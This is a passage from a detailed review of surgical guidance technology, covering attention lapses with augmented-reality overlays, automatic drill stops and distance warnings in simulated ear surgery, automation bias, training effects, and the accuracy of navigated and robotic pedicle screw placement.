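A 2015 experiment in the journal Surgical Endoscopy, also covered in the review by Hults and colleagues, had a contrasting result. Seventy-three surgeons and surgical residents watched a video of a robotic kidney operation with no overlay, a wireframe overlay or a solid overlay. About half also had to count the movements of two instruments. A swab was visible near the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle.

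| Group | Noticed the swab | Noticed the suture |
|---|---|---|
| No overlay | 7 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Wireframe | 7 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Solid overlay | 5 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| Counting movements | 3 of 39 | 35 of 39 |
| Only watching | 16 of 34 | 31 of 34 |

Counting reduced the share of people who noticed the swab from 47% to 8%, but the overlay made no clear difference. The researchers argued that extra mental work also explains the earlier results. Dixon's participants had to keep the tracked probe and the reference frame in the camera's view while using the guidance, but people watching a video had no equipment to manage.

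This could explain the 2013 result, in which only one group had guidance. It explains the 2014 result less well, because both groups were navigating and the overlay group still noticed the screw less often, if that difference was real.

Another explanation seems at least as good. In Dixon's task the overlay showed people where to go, so they had a reason to concentrate on it. In the video experiment nobody was steering anything, and the counting task was about the instruments. People could ignore the overlay without doing any worse, which would explain why it took little of their attention.

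The video experiment also had little power to detect an effect. Nearly everyone saw the suture, and almost nobody who was counting saw the swab, so a difference could show up mainly among the 34 people who were only watching, and they were split among three displays. Even with all 73 people included, the results are compatible with an overlay lowering the share of people who notice the swab by 25 percentage points. The results are hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the one in Dixon's first experiment, but they don't show that overlays are harmless when surgeons use them to navigate.

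### How far the experiments apply to real operations

None of these four experiments took place during an operation on a patient. The participants had one short task, whereas a surgeon is responsible for the whole patient and knows that complications happen. Hults and colleagues would attribute much of what a surgeon misses to divided attention rather than inattentional blindness, because the surgeon is already keeping some watch for trouble. They argue that most of the medical experiments, including those with overlays, can't distinguish the two.

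The harm to the patient is the same either way, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Training and experience can help people watch for problems they know about, but may not help much with something nobody expected. In one of the reviewed experiments, 38 of 46 medical students noticed a simulated patient's head moving in a video of an operation, compared with 13 of 31 qualified anaesthetists. The anaesthetists may have been better at ignoring what seemed irrelevant to their job. The surgical studies were too small to show whether experienced surgeons notice more than trainees.

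Real operations last longer than the experiments and involve more distractions, which could make missed hazards more common, but assistants and nurses are also watching, which could make them less common. It seems safe to conclude that skilled people often miss visible hazards while navigating, but it is much less certain how much an overlay adds to the risk.

Surgeons would find it hard to estimate that risk from their own practice. Suppose one operation in 100 contains a visible hazard that nobody expects, and surgeons miss it as often as those in Dixon's first experiment missed both hazards. In 10,000 operations, 100 would contain such a hazard, and surgeons would miss it in 29 of them with the ordinary view and in 93 with the overlay. That is about one extra miss in every 150 operations, and the surgeon may never learn of it, while the overlay improves accuracy every time.

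### The case for overlays

Looking away from the patient also has drawbacks. Surgeons can't see the surgical field while they look at another monitor. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* describes how conventional navigation draws the surgeon's attention to a remote screen, and cites an experiment in which distraction made simulated keyhole tasks take 30% to 40% longer.

In *Visual marker-based augmented reality for intraoperative ultrasound in minimally invasive surgery*, an ultrasound overlay reduced how often surgeons shifted their gaze between monitors while searching for targets such as liver tumours, from an average of 8.4 times to 1.8. The searches were no faster, taking 23.8 seconds with the overlay and 22.1 seconds without it.

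People can look at something without noticing it. Hults and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 of 24 radiologists missed a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan, although eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. Fewer gaze shifts are therefore weak evidence that a surgeon is more aware of the patient.

Evidence from anaesthesia is mixed. According to *Current Clinical and Educational Uses of Immersive Reality in Anesthesia*, 12 anaesthetists in a simulation still noticed events while wearing a headset that displayed vital signs, and the headset may have helped them notice some events sooner when their hands were busy. Other researchers found that headsets might make people less likely to detect unexpected events.

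The most useful comparison for surgeons may be *Perfect registration leads to imperfect performance* (2019), because it measured mistakes in the operation itself. Thirty-six experienced surgeons removed gallbladders on a simulator, where the overlay could be aligned perfectly. They had either the overlay, unaligned images beside the surgical view, or no guidance. Both kinds of guidance led to significantly fewer perforations and serious complications than none. The images beside the view led to fewer of both than the overlay, which surgeons found more distracting. Unaligned images may therefore be safer than even a perfectly aligned overlay, at least in a simulator.

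More elaborate graphics don't necessarily improve navigation either. In *Three-dimensional virtual navigation versus conventional image guidance*, Dixon, Chan and colleagues had 37 surgeons and trainees find landmarks in a cadaver's sinuses with two kinds of guidance, both shown on a monitor next to the endoscope video. The average error was 5.7 mm with a realistic three-dimensional view and 6.1 mm with ordinary scan slices. The researchers considered this difference too small to matter, and they did not measure distraction.

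### Overlays now entering practice

Surgeons already use overlays on patients in the same part of the head that Dixon's participants navigated. *The Role of Virtual and Augmented Reality in Transsphenoidal Surgical Approaches* describes operations through the nose to the area around the pituitary gland, including one series of 165 patients. The series report better orientation, smooth workflow, high ratings from surgeons and good accuracy, but none of these measures would show whether a surgeon had missed something in plain view.

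*First use of augmented reality headset in minimally invasive general surgery* (Broderick, Spurzem and colleagues, 2025) reports the first US series of keyhole operations in which surgeons wore an Apple Vision Pro. The paper presents the headset as a way to avoid diverting attention to external monitors.

The joint-surgery system that Eydis reported on in July 2026 is Smith+Nephew's TESSA. Its first approved use is reconstructing a torn anterior cruciate ligament in the knee. The surgeon drills a tunnel in the thighbone to hold the new ligament, and the system's overlay shows where the tunnel should go. The system tracks markers the surgeon temporarily attaches inside the joint. ReachMD, a medical education outlet, reported that the company planned to launch TESSA in the third quarter of 2026.

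The FDA's classification order (2026) lists the risks of this type of device and the tests that manufacturers must do. Manufacturers have to measure accuracy in a realistic model, such as a cadaver, and check the image quality and any delay in the video. They must also show that the intended users can use the device correctly by following its instructions. The listed risks include malfunction and improper use, but not distraction, and no test has to include an unexpected finding. A surgeon who places the tunnel correctly could pass the usability test despite overlooking a loose fragment beside it.

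The order doesn't give the results of TESSA's own tests. Smith+Nephew may have looked at what surgeons notice, but the FDA didn't require that for this type of device.

The benefit to patients may also be modest. *Research progress on the application of mixed reality technology*, a review of the same operation, reports that navigation improves tunnel position but often makes no significant difference to short-term results, particularly when the surgeon is experienced. If that holds for TESSA, even a small loss of attention to the rest of the joint could cancel the benefit.

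### What surgeons and manufacturers can do

Some of the obvious precautions have at least some experimental support, and others are only reasonable inferences from how attention works.

| Precaution | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show guidance beside the surgical view | Tested: fewer complications than with an overlay in a simulator, and probably better noticing of the screw in 2014 |
| Give the surgeon fewer other tasks | Tested on video: 47% noticed the swab when only watching, 8% when counting |
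| Use outlines instead of solid shapes | Tested, but the groups were too small to show a difference |
| Let the surgeon call up the overlay when needed | Tested on novices: 4 of 10 noticed the clip, compared with 9 of 10 without guidance |
| Switch the overlay off at set moments | Untested in these experiments |
| Have someone else watch the plain video | Untested in these experiments |

Given the result with novices, letting surgeons turn the overlay off whenever they choose is probably not enough. A fixed routine is more promising. The surgeon could turn the overlay off and look over the whole field on reaching the target, before any step that can't be undone, and before closing. In a knee operation, the surgeon could also inspect the joint before first turning the overlay on. Each check takes seconds, shows any tissue the graphics would hide, and lets the surgeon focus only on looking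 for surprises.

Hults and colleagues suggest additional review by people with different expectations or goals. In an operating room, an assistant could be explicitly assigned to watch the video without the overlay and report anything odd. Unlike the second crew member in Skitka's flight simulator, the assistant should have no other task while watching.

There is little evidence so far that training helps. *Efficacy of a Mindfulness-Based Intervention in Ameliorating Inattentional Blindness Amongst Young Neurosurgeons* tested a mindfulness course, and surgeons who had taken it made smaller errors when unexpectedly asked how many swabs they had seen in a video. Hults and colleagues point out that the surgeons may have expected to see swabs, and that some may have guessed the number.

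Manufacturers could include an unexpected finding in the cadaver tests they already do. Under the review's guidelines, each participant should face a single hazard unrelated to the assigned task, and the researchers should state exactly what counts as noticing it. The comparison group should have the same guidance on a separate monitor. The test would need about 50 people in each group, twice as many as Dixon had, for an 80% chance of confirming a drop in noticing as large as the one in Dixon's follow-up, from 60% to 32%.

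## Working with a system that warns the surgeon or stops the drill

An overlay shows where structures lie, but the surgeon still has to notice when an instrument gets too close to one. Two kinds of system take over part of that job. A distance warning signals that the instrument is approaching a structure at risk, and the surgeon decides what to do. Navigated control stops the instrument itself. Either can protect the patient if the surgeon slips, but both rely on the same registration that places the cursor on the screen, so a registration error also weakens the protection.

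### How the system stops the drill

Psychologists in Berlin and surgeons in Leipzig have tested navigated control in a series of experiments on mastoidectomy, an operation in which a surgeon drills away infected bone behind the ear. Any infected bone left behind may cause a new infection, but the facial nerve and the sigmoid sinus, a large vein that drains blood from the brain, run through the same area. Surgeons normally protect the nerve and the vein by uncovering them on purpose, so that they know where both are.

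Navigated control works in four steps:

1. Before the operation, someone marks on the CT scan the region in which the surgeon may drill, leaving out the structures at risk.
2. In the operating room, the team registers the patient, and a camera starts tracking the drill.
3. During the drilling, the computer continuously calculates the distance between the drill and the border of the region.
4. When the drill reaches the border, the computer switches it off.

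A system that only warns gives the surgeon a signal instead of stopping the drill. A third option is to resist the surgeon's hand at the border. Drobinsky, Lindemann and colleagues tested such virtual walls in *Usability of Haptic Volumetric Assistance for Surgical Navigation Tasks* and found that users crossed the border less often, provided the walls were stiff enough.

The marked region is the most bone that is safe to remove, not the amount the surgeon should remove. Luz, Manzey and colleagues, in *Einfluss einer Navigated Control-Unterstützung auf die Qualität des Operationsergebnisses* (2012), cite earlier tests in which surgeons removed 34 to 40% less bone from the ear than the region allowed. In the spine, they left an average of 2.08 to 2.66 mm of bone above the planned surface. The automatic stop is safest as a backup for a surgeon who would usually have stopped without it.

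### When the border is in the wrong place

The border exists only on the scan, and the registration determines where it falls in the patient. If the registration is off by 3 mm, so is the border. Drift during the operation moves the border in the same way.

Suppose the planner leaves a margin *m* between the border and the facial nerve, and alignment error shifts the border towards the nerve by *e*. The drill then stops *m* − *e* from the nerve. With a margin of 2 mm and an error of 1.5 mm, it stops 0.5 mm away. With an error of 3 mm, the border lies 1 mm past the surface of the nerve, so the drill injures the nerve before it stops. If the 3 mm error is in the opposite direction, the drill stops 5 mm from the nerve, which is safe for the nerve but may leave infected bone behind.

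The planner can reduce the risk with a wider margin. If *e* is normally distributed across patients with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 mm, the border lies past the surface of the nerve in about 16% of operations with a 1 mm margin and about 2.3% with a 2 mm margin. But a wider margin puts more of the infected bone out of reach, and a surgeon who wants to remove that bone has to switch the protection off.

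The surgeon can't detect a shifted border from the monitor. The computer uses the same alignment to position the cursor and to stop the drill, so the cursor is exactly at the border on the screen when the drill stops, even if the border has shifted. The surgeon needs evidence from the patient, such as the wall of the vein showing through the thinned bone.

Navigated control switches the drill off when something blocks the camera's view of it, because the system can no longer calculate the distance. This is a nuisance but not a direct danger to the patient. A bad registration is more dangerous, but it doesn't trigger a stop because the tracking still works. After dozens of unnecessary stops, a surgeon may conclude that the system errs on the side of caution, even though it doesn't stop the drill for its most serious fault.

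### What German surgeons said about checking

Before testing navigated control, the Berlin group surveyed surgeons about ordinary navigation with a pointer. *Automation in Surgery* (Bahner-Heyne, Roettger and colleagues, 2009) reports answers from 213 surgeons at 94 German hospitals. *Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009) is the journal article on the same survey.

The surgeons rated their overall workload about the same with navigation as without it. They felt it reduced effort and frustration but increased mental demands and time pressure. They also reported better situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The survey did not measure injuries.

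About a fifth of the surgeons (42, or 19.6%) did not usually repeat the accuracy check during long operations, but only seven (3.2%) said they skipped it before a critical step. At least 35 of the 42 therefore did check again when an error would have mattered most. The claim that some 20% of surgeons rely too much on navigation is based mainly on the 19.6% figure and overstates the problem.

Fifteen surgeons (7%) said they would follow the system if it contradicted their own assessment, which is the situation where commission errors happen. But this answer alone doesn't prove automation bias, because the system is sometimes right when the surgeon is wrong, and a surgeon who has just confirmed the alignment may have good reason to follow the system.

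Only ten surgeons (4.7%) doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction. This confidence is hard to reconcile with the experiments on checking registrations, in which people missed many errors even while looking for them, though few of the participants were surgeons. The survey can't show whether the confidence is justified, because the surgeons answered questions about imagined failures and nobody observed them in a real one. The heads of the hospitals also chose who received the questionnaire. Bahner-Heyne and colleagues nevertheless recommend making the checks compulsory instead of leaving them to each surgeon, which seems sensible because a check takes little effort.

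### Fourteen novices and an artificial skull

Luz, Mueller and colleagues describe the group's first experiment on navigated control in *Automation in Surgery* (2010), a different paper from the survey of the same name. The experiment used an artificial skull with replaceable ear bones, which were 3D-printed from patients' CT scans. Sensors inside the bones recorded any injury to the vein, the nerve and most of the other delicate structures. Seventeen medical students and newly qualified doctors took part, but the researchers excluded three because of technical problems or because they took more than three hours.

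The remaining 14 had never done a mastoidectomy. After two practice operations without help, each operated once with navigated control and once without it, half of them starting with navigated control. The researchers made the task harder by using bones in which the vein lay in an unusually exposed position. They also played a sound about every 90 seconds, and participants had to respond with a foot pedal. A slow response suggested that the operation was taking up most of their attention.

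| Result | No aid | Navigated control |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average time | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Workload rating (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Frustration rating (0 to 20) | 6.4 | 15.0 |
| Response time to the sound | 1.04 seconds | 1.15 seconds |
| Questions about the anatomy answered correctly | 1.64 of 3 | 1.0 of 3 |
| Excess bone removed | 1,793 mm³ | 464 mm³ |
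| Infected bone left behind | 449 mm³ | 688 mm³ |

All three injuries were to the vein and would have had severe consequences in a real patient. The difference in injuries could still be due to chance, because if the aid had no effect, all three would happen with the aid or all three without it one time in four. The smaller amount of excess bone removed is stronger evidence that the aid kept people away from danger. An experienced surgeon who rated the finished bones without knowing how they had been drilled also judged complications less likely with the aid.

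Participants found the aid exhausting to use, mostly because of false stops. The camera often lost sight of the drill, which then stopped just as it would have at the border. To find out why, participants had to look up from the microscope and study the navigation screen. Even so, their heart rates were lower with the aid. The researchers attribute this to the lower risk of injury, though the many pauses may also have contributed.

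The aid never let the drill go past a correctly placed border, so the experiment did not test what happens when the protection fails. To measure situation awareness, the researchers interrupted each operation and asked about the position of structures, the steps already completed, the distances to structures at risk and the time remaining. People with the aid did worse only on the specifics of the anatomy, including the position of the vein that the aid was protecting, so they might have been slower to notice a misplaced border. However, this was one weak result among four measures, and participants judged the distances equally well with and without the aid.

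The amount of infected bone left behind suggests that a problem did occur. Luz and colleagues had expected no difference, because the border stops a surgeon from removing too much bone, not too little. They suspect that some participants mistook a false stop for the border and stopped drilling at that spot too early. If so, these were commission errors, because the participants acted on a wrong signal that they could have checked on the screen. Nobody had planned the false stops or recorded how participants responded to each one, so this explanation remains a guess.

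The two effects on the bone are also hard to weigh against each other. The 2012 paper concludes that the aid was beneficial overall because it prevented 1,329 mm³ of excess removal and left only 239 mm³ more infected bone. But losing a cubic millimetre of healthy bone matters little unless something delicate lies behind it, whereas leaving a small pocket of infection may mean a second operation. The comparison also favours the aid because the researchers measured every bone against the best one in the sample, which was drilled with navigated control.

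### Experienced surgeons, and warnings instead of stops

Novices make more slips than surgeons, so they have more to gain from a safety stop. The group therefore repeated the experiment with seven experienced ear, nose and throat surgeons and published the results in 2013. Navigated control improved the quality of the result and reduced signs of physical strain, but it took more time and felt like more work. The researchers also measured situation awareness, but they listed only time and workload as drawbacks. They compared the aid with no aid and did not test what happened when the guidance was wrong.

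In *Auswirkungen von Navigated-Control (NC) Systemen auf die Leistung*, Luz, Manzey and colleagues (2011) report that these surgeons took 34 minutes with the aid and 23 minutes without it. That is about 48% longer, close to the 56% for the novices, so surgical experience did little to reduce the relative delay. Experience with the device might reduce it more, but based on their survey on ordinary navigation, Luz and colleagues expect the delay to last for at least the first 60 to 100 operations with the system.

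Many of these drawbacks come from the interruption, which suggested that a less intrusive aid might protect patients just as well. In 2015, the group reported testing this idea on 18 surgeons, who performed the simulated operation with navigated control, with distance control and with no navigation. Distance control reports the drill's distance from structures at risk and lets the surgeon decide whether to stop. Its benefits for safety and physical strain were similar to those of navigated control, but it increased operating time and workload less and had less effect on situation awareness.

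A warning therefore looks like the better choice when the guidance is right. But with only 18 participants and few injuries, the experiment could have missed a real difference in safety. A warning also protects only a surgeon who reacts to it, and a surgeon in a real operation may be tired or distracted. The experiment didn't test wrong guidance, so it can't show which aid is safer when the registration is off. A shifted border delays a warning by as much as it delays a stop. Distance information may still have an advantage, because a surgeon can compare it with the anatomy throughout the drilling, whereas a stop allows a comparison only at the border.

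*Distance control and virtual drilling improves anatomical orientation during anterior petrosectomy* tested distance information in a different operation, in which surgeons drill through part of the skull base. Five expert surgeons from three hospitals did ten of these approaches on cadavers, with either the new feedback or standard guidance. The feedback reportedly improved their orientation, whereas novices using navigated control knew less about the anatomy when the drill stopped by itself.

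Luz, Strauss and Manzey (2017), in *Impact of image-guided surgery on surgeons' performance*, reviewed the wider literature and made the same distinction between systems that inform surgeons and systems that intervene. Both kinds improved safety and surgical results. Systems that inform also seemed to shorten operations and reduce workload. Systems that intervene could lengthen operations and increase workload, although they reduced physical strain. The finding about shorter operations needs some caution because surgeons in the 2009 survey reported more time pressure with a system that only informs. Comparisons between separate studies also mix the effect of intervening with other differences, such as how often the camera lost sight of the drill. The 2015 experiment avoids this problem because the same surgeons used both kinds of aid.

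### What happens when the guidance is wrong

None of the Berlin and Leipzig experiments planted an error in the navigation and recorded whether surgeons followed it, so they measured reliance only indirectly. As long as the border is correct, a surgeon who has stopped watching for the vein does as well as an attentive one, and the only signs of inattention are slower responses or a worse memory of the anatomy. The results also show the aid at its best, because they include the benefit of a correct border but not the harm from a wrong one.

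As a rough calculation, let *u* be the chance of an injury without the aid, *f* the share of operations in which the border is too deep to protect the patient, and *q* the chance that a surgeon using the aid causes an injury in such an operation. If the aid prevents every injury when the border is right, it reduces injuries overall as long as *f* × *q* is less than *u*.

For the novices, *u* was about 21%. Even if every wrong border led to an injury, the aid would help them unless more than a fifth of all borders were wrong. For a skilled surgeon who injures something in only 1% of operations, the aid would do more harm than good once *q* exceeded about 44%, if 2.3% of borders are too deep, as in the earlier example with a 2 mm margin. The 1% is an assumption, and a wrong border will rarely cause an injury if the surgeon stops well before it. But by this calculation, a better surgeon needs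 a more reliable border, and the value of the aid depends on *q*, which none of these experiments measured.

The closest evidence comes from Skitka's flight simulator, where students with an automated aid often missed events that it failed to announce. A system that fails to stop the drill when it should is failing in the same way, and this would lead to an omission error. Surgeons can see the bone directly and may miss far fewer of these failures, but that doesn't justify assuming they would miss almost none.

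*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Experience of the radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
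|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. These rates don't carry over to the operating room. A radiologist choosing between categories on a doubtful image has less to go on than a surgeon who can see and feel the bone, and 12 wrong suggestions out of 40 is an unusually high share. But a radiologist can take as long as necessary over an image that doesn't change, while a surgeon may have to decide while the patient is bleeding.

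Live, hands-on work has been studied much less. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, no experiment has yet given people deliberately wrong AI advice while they perform ultrasound scans. Surgical experiments of this kind also seem to be rare. The studies of planted misalignments in X-rays and overlays are related, but they asked participants to look for errors.

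The artificial skull would suit such an experiment. The researchers could have surgeons do several operations with a correct border, then move the border 3 mm towards the vein without telling them. The sensors would record who drilled into the vein, and no patient would be at risk. Running the test with a system that stops the drill, with one that warns the surgeon and with no aid would show whether warnings still have an advantage when the guidance is wrong.

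### Learning to operate with guidance

The surgeons in the 2009 survey were not worried about losing their own skills, but they expected novices who trained with navigation to develop weaker ones. In 2011, the Berlin and Leipzig group tested this with 21 medical students. Ten practised the simulated mastoidectomy without an aid and 11 practised with navigated control, for five sessions of about 90 minutes each. All operated without the aid before and after training.

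Three students injured a structure before the training, one in the group without the aid and two in the other, and none did afterwards. Both groups worked faster after the training, reported less workload and knew more about the anatomy, with average scores rising from 1.1 to 2.0 correct answers out of three. None of these gains differed significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that the automatic stop may have worked like training wheels, blocking mistakes while the students learned to navigate on their own.

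This is reassuring about the first few operations, but the experiment could easily have missed some harm. Neither group caused any injuries after training, so the results couldn't show which had become safer. The students who trained without the aid received better ratings for the overall quality of their work, and the groups may have differed in how much their quality improved. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 21 people it was too large to dismiss. The students could also check the guidance against the bone by looking at it directly. Trainees may be more tempted to depend on the system in keyhole surgery, where it is harder to keep one's bearings.

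A more recent pilot study compared two kinds of guidance in a task that resembles keyhole surgery. Nelson, Kas and colleagues, in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants* (2025), had 24 people with no experience of the task steer a virtual camera with a mouse and keyboard until they could see a target inside a box. One group had no help, a second saw an extra view of the whole scene, and a third received instructions on where to move the mouse and which keys to press. After four training sessions, everyone took a test without help.

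In the test, people who had trained with the extra view moved the camera along paths that averaged 1.57 times the ideal length, compared with 2.75 times for those who had trained with instructions. The difference was statistically significant. The instruction group also did worse than the unaided group on all four measures, but those differences could be due to chance. Nelson and colleagues found no significant dependence on the aids, though with eight people per group they could have detected only a large effect. The pattern fits the findings on surgeons, for whom information had fewer drawbacks than intervention, but a mouse-and-keyboard task differs greatly from an operation.

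Both studies tested whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is gone, a test that *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* describes as critical. Trainees who pass it might still miss wrong guidance, because a misplaced border is less obvious than a missing aid. The pilot study came closer to testing this, since its aids showed the target's angle with a random error, typically up to 15 degrees. But the researchers reported averages over whole sessions, which don't show whether people followed the instructions when the error was large.

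## Placing pedicle screws with navigation or a robot

The experiments on artificial ear bones could not show how guidance performs in patients. Spine surgery offers better evidence, because a CT scan after the operation reveals where each screw went. Surgeons use pedicle screws with metal rods to hold vertebrae still while the bone heals, for instance after a fracture or when straightening a curved spine. Each screw enters from the back and passes through the pedicle, a narrow channel of bone that leads into the thick front part of the vertebra. The spinal cord or a nerve root lies just beyond the channel's inner wall. Surgeons call it a pedicle breach when a screw breaks through any of the channel's walls.

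A surgeon working freehand chooses the screw's entry point and direction from landmarks on the bone, usually with the help of X-rays. With navigation, the surgeon does the same work but also uses the monitor. Most spine robots hold a guide in line with a planned path, and the surgeon drills and inserts the screw through it.

### The millimetres available

In 2001, Rampersaud and colleagues calculated how far a screw can stray before it breaches the pedicle. The margin ranged from 3.8 mm to 0.0 mm depending on the vertebra. At the tightest levels, the screw fills the whole pedicle. According to *Impact of a novel spine stabilization technique on intervertebral movement*, pedicles are 3.5 to 5 mm wide in much of the chest region and 4 to 5.5 mm in the neck.

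Engineers usually allow for a small breach as well. In *A New Approach in High Precision Bone Surgery* (2017), Theisgen, Jeromin and colleagues assume a screw 1 mm narrower than the pedicle, which leaves half a millimetre on each side. At most levels of the spine, the space around the spinal cord allows a screw to breach the inner side by a further 2 mm without complications, but in the upper chest region the limit is 1 mm. They therefore require a guidance system to be accurate to within 1.5 mm in either direction, which is the half millimetre plus that 1 mm. The angle matters too, because a drill that starts at the right spot but points four degrees off is 2.1 mm out of place after 30 mm.

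Researchers grade the result with the Gertzbein–Robbins scale, which *Fully automated determination of robotic pedicle screw accuracy and precision* sets out as follows:

| Grade | Distance the screw extends through the wall |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Less than 2 mm |
| C | 2 mm to less than 4 mm |
| D | 4 mm to less than 6 mm |
| E | 6 mm or more |

Most studies count grades A and B as acceptable. That standard is lenient in the upper chest region, where a screw can go 1.9 mm through the inner wall and still get a B, although that exceeds the safe distance that Theisgen and colleagues use. The grade also depends on who reads the scan and from which angle, and the metal screw blurs the image.

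A screw can breach the pedicle without injuring the patient. Recent studies report rates of return to the operating room for misplaced screws of 0.26% to 1.1%, and these cases are only a small part of all misplaced screws. A surgeon who hears only about second operations will therefore underestimate how often screws miss.

### Repeat operations and nerve injuries

The largest recent comparison is by Singh, Sylvain and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Image-Guided Screw Placement on Unexpected Return*, who pooled 21 studies with 91,285 patients. An odds ratio below 1 favours guidance over freehand placement:

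| Result | Freehand | Navigation | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients needing hardware revision, unadjusted | 1.35% | 1.50% | 1.15% |
| Odds ratio for hardware revision (95% confidence interval) | 1 | 0.51 (0.35–0.77) | 0.83 (0.35–2.00) |
| Odds ratio for any unplanned return to surgery (95% confidence interval) | 1 | 0.63 (0.51–0.77) | 0.96 (0.51–1.79) |

The first two rows seem to contradict each other because navigated patients needed slightly more revisions overall than freehand patients, yet navigation roughly halved the odds of revision. The raw percentages mix all the patients together, while the odds ratios come from comparing patients within each study and then combining the studies. Surgeons used navigation more often for deformities, injuries and operations on several vertebrae, which are riskier.

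Comparing within studies doesn't fully remove that problem, since surgeons in the same hospital may also choose navigation for particular patients. Nineteen of the 21 studies were retrospective, and Singh and colleagues rate the overall risk of bias as high. If the halving is real, it would lower a revision rate of 1.35% to about 0.7%, or about one fewer revision for every 150 patients.

The result for robots is weak evidence either way, because only about 550 of the patients had robotic surgery, nearly all for worn lower spines. The average follow-up of six to seven months would also miss later revisions.

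Evidence on nerve injury is even more limited. Matur, Palmisciano and colleagues (2023), in *Robotic And Navigated Pedicle Screws Are Safer and More Accurate*, combined randomised trials and found half the risk of nerve root injury with guidance, but the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.11 to 2.30, so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to more than a doubling. For repeat surgery to revise a screw, the relative risk was 0.28, with an interval from 0.07 to 1.13. These two results are too uncertain to support the title's claim of greater safety, though the accuracy advantage was clearer.

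Guidance may also cause harm unrelated to how accurately the screws are placed. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which 4.9% of patients operated on with three-dimensional navigation returned to surgery for infection, compared with 0.6% of those operated on without it. The difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, and another study found fewer returns to surgery for wound problems with navigation. Across all the studies, image guidance made no clear difference to reoperations unrelated to the hardware.

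### Accuracy

*Robot-assisted technique versus freehand technique for spine surgery*, a 2025 review of meta-analyses, found that 12 of 15 favoured robots for placing screws entirely inside the pedicle. Only 7 of 12 favoured robots for placing acceptable screws, a measure that also allows breaches of less than 2 mm. Much of the robots' advantage may therefore lie in avoiding these small breaches, which rarely harm patients. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-assisted spinal surgery*, have moderate confidence that robots improve accuracy, but low confidence in any effect on complications or revisions. They found no consistent advantage in how patients rated their own recovery.

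Robots aren't clearly more accurate than navigation without a robot. *Accuracy of Current Techniques for Placement of Pedicle Screws in the Spine* (Perdomo-Pantoja, Ishida and colleagues, 2019) analysed 51,161 screws. According to *Comparative analysis of the pedicle screw accuracy, screw revision and loosening rate*, navigation with CT during surgery was more accurate than robots overall, although robots caused fewer breaches of the pedicle's inner wall in the chest region. This exception matters because the inner wall faces the spinal cord.

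The benefit of guidance depends heavily on how well the surgeon places screws without it. Reported freehand misplacement rates are 5% to 41% in the lower back and 3% to 55% in the chest region, according to *Accuracy and Safety Between Robot-Assisted and Conventional Freehand Fluoroscope-Assisted Placement*. *State of the art review of new technologies in spine deformity surgery* concludes that a skilled surgeon may match or outperform CT navigation, and that navigation is most likely to help when the anatomy is badly distorted, the operation is a repeat or the surgeon is less experienced.

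Navigation did worse in at least one recent comparison. *Power-drill fluoroscopy-controlled technique as an alternative to navigation-assisted pedicle screw placement* compared navigation with a power drill that the surgeon guided by live X-ray, in matched patients. Ten of the 154 navigated screws went 2 mm or more through the pedicle wall, compared with 4 of the 224 placed with the drill. Five navigated screws and none of the others were off by at least 4 mm. The study was retrospective, so the groups may still have differed, but it shows that a simpler method can work as well as navigation when the surgeon is practised in it.

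### The trial in which the robot did worse

The best-known negative result comes from a randomised trial in Munich led by Florian Ringel. The trial tested SpineAssist, a small robot that surgeons fixed to the patient. It matched a CT scan to X-rays taken in the operating room, then aimed a guide according to a plan made on the scan.

*Miniature robot-assisted versus free-hand lumbar pedicle screw placement* (Reinke, Stüer and colleagues, 2010) reported on the first 54 patients, 27 in the freehand group and 27 in the robot group. Eight of the 130 freehand screws (6.2%) were out of position, compared with 14 of the 114 robot-guided screws (12.3%). One freehand screw and ten robot-guided screws needed revision. The operations took about as long with the robot as without it, but planning added 23 minutes.

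The final result, which Ringel and colleagues published in 2012, was similar. According to *Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery*, 85% of robot-guided screws were accurate, compared with 93% of freehand screws. Reinke and colleagues suspected two causes: the way the robot was attached to the patient, and drill guides that slipped on the bone. Either problem could misplace a screw even if the plan was perfect.

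The Munich trial had few patients, and counting screws makes its result look more precise than it was, because one loose attachment can cause every screw in the same patient to be misplaced. It also tested an early robot. *Utility of a Navigated High-Speed Drill in Robotic-Assisted Screw Placement* cites a meta-analysis in which the older generation of robots placed 97% of screws acceptably and the newer generation 99%. The Munich result was unusually poor even compared with the older robots' average.

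Newer equipment doesn't always give better results, however. *Robotic-Guided Spine Surgery* describes a series with Cirq, a newer robotic arm, in which 89% of 688 screws were acceptable and 2.9% needed revision. It attributes these results partly to patients having brittle bones, tumours or infections, and partly to errors in registering the navigated screwdriver. Cirq users increasingly recommend inserting a thin guide wire with the robot, then placing the screw over it without navigation, under X-ray if necessary.

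### How guidance goes wrong in the spine

A knocked reference frame shifts every later screw in the same direction. In the lower back, surgeons often pin the frame to the pelvis (Sommer, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021, *Image Guidance in Spinal Surgery*). If the frame turns by one degree, a vertebra 150 mm away appears 2.6 mm out of place on the monitor, which is too much for a narrow pedicle. A software fault, such as the one behind Brainlab's recall of spine navigation software, can also show the instrument in the wrong place.

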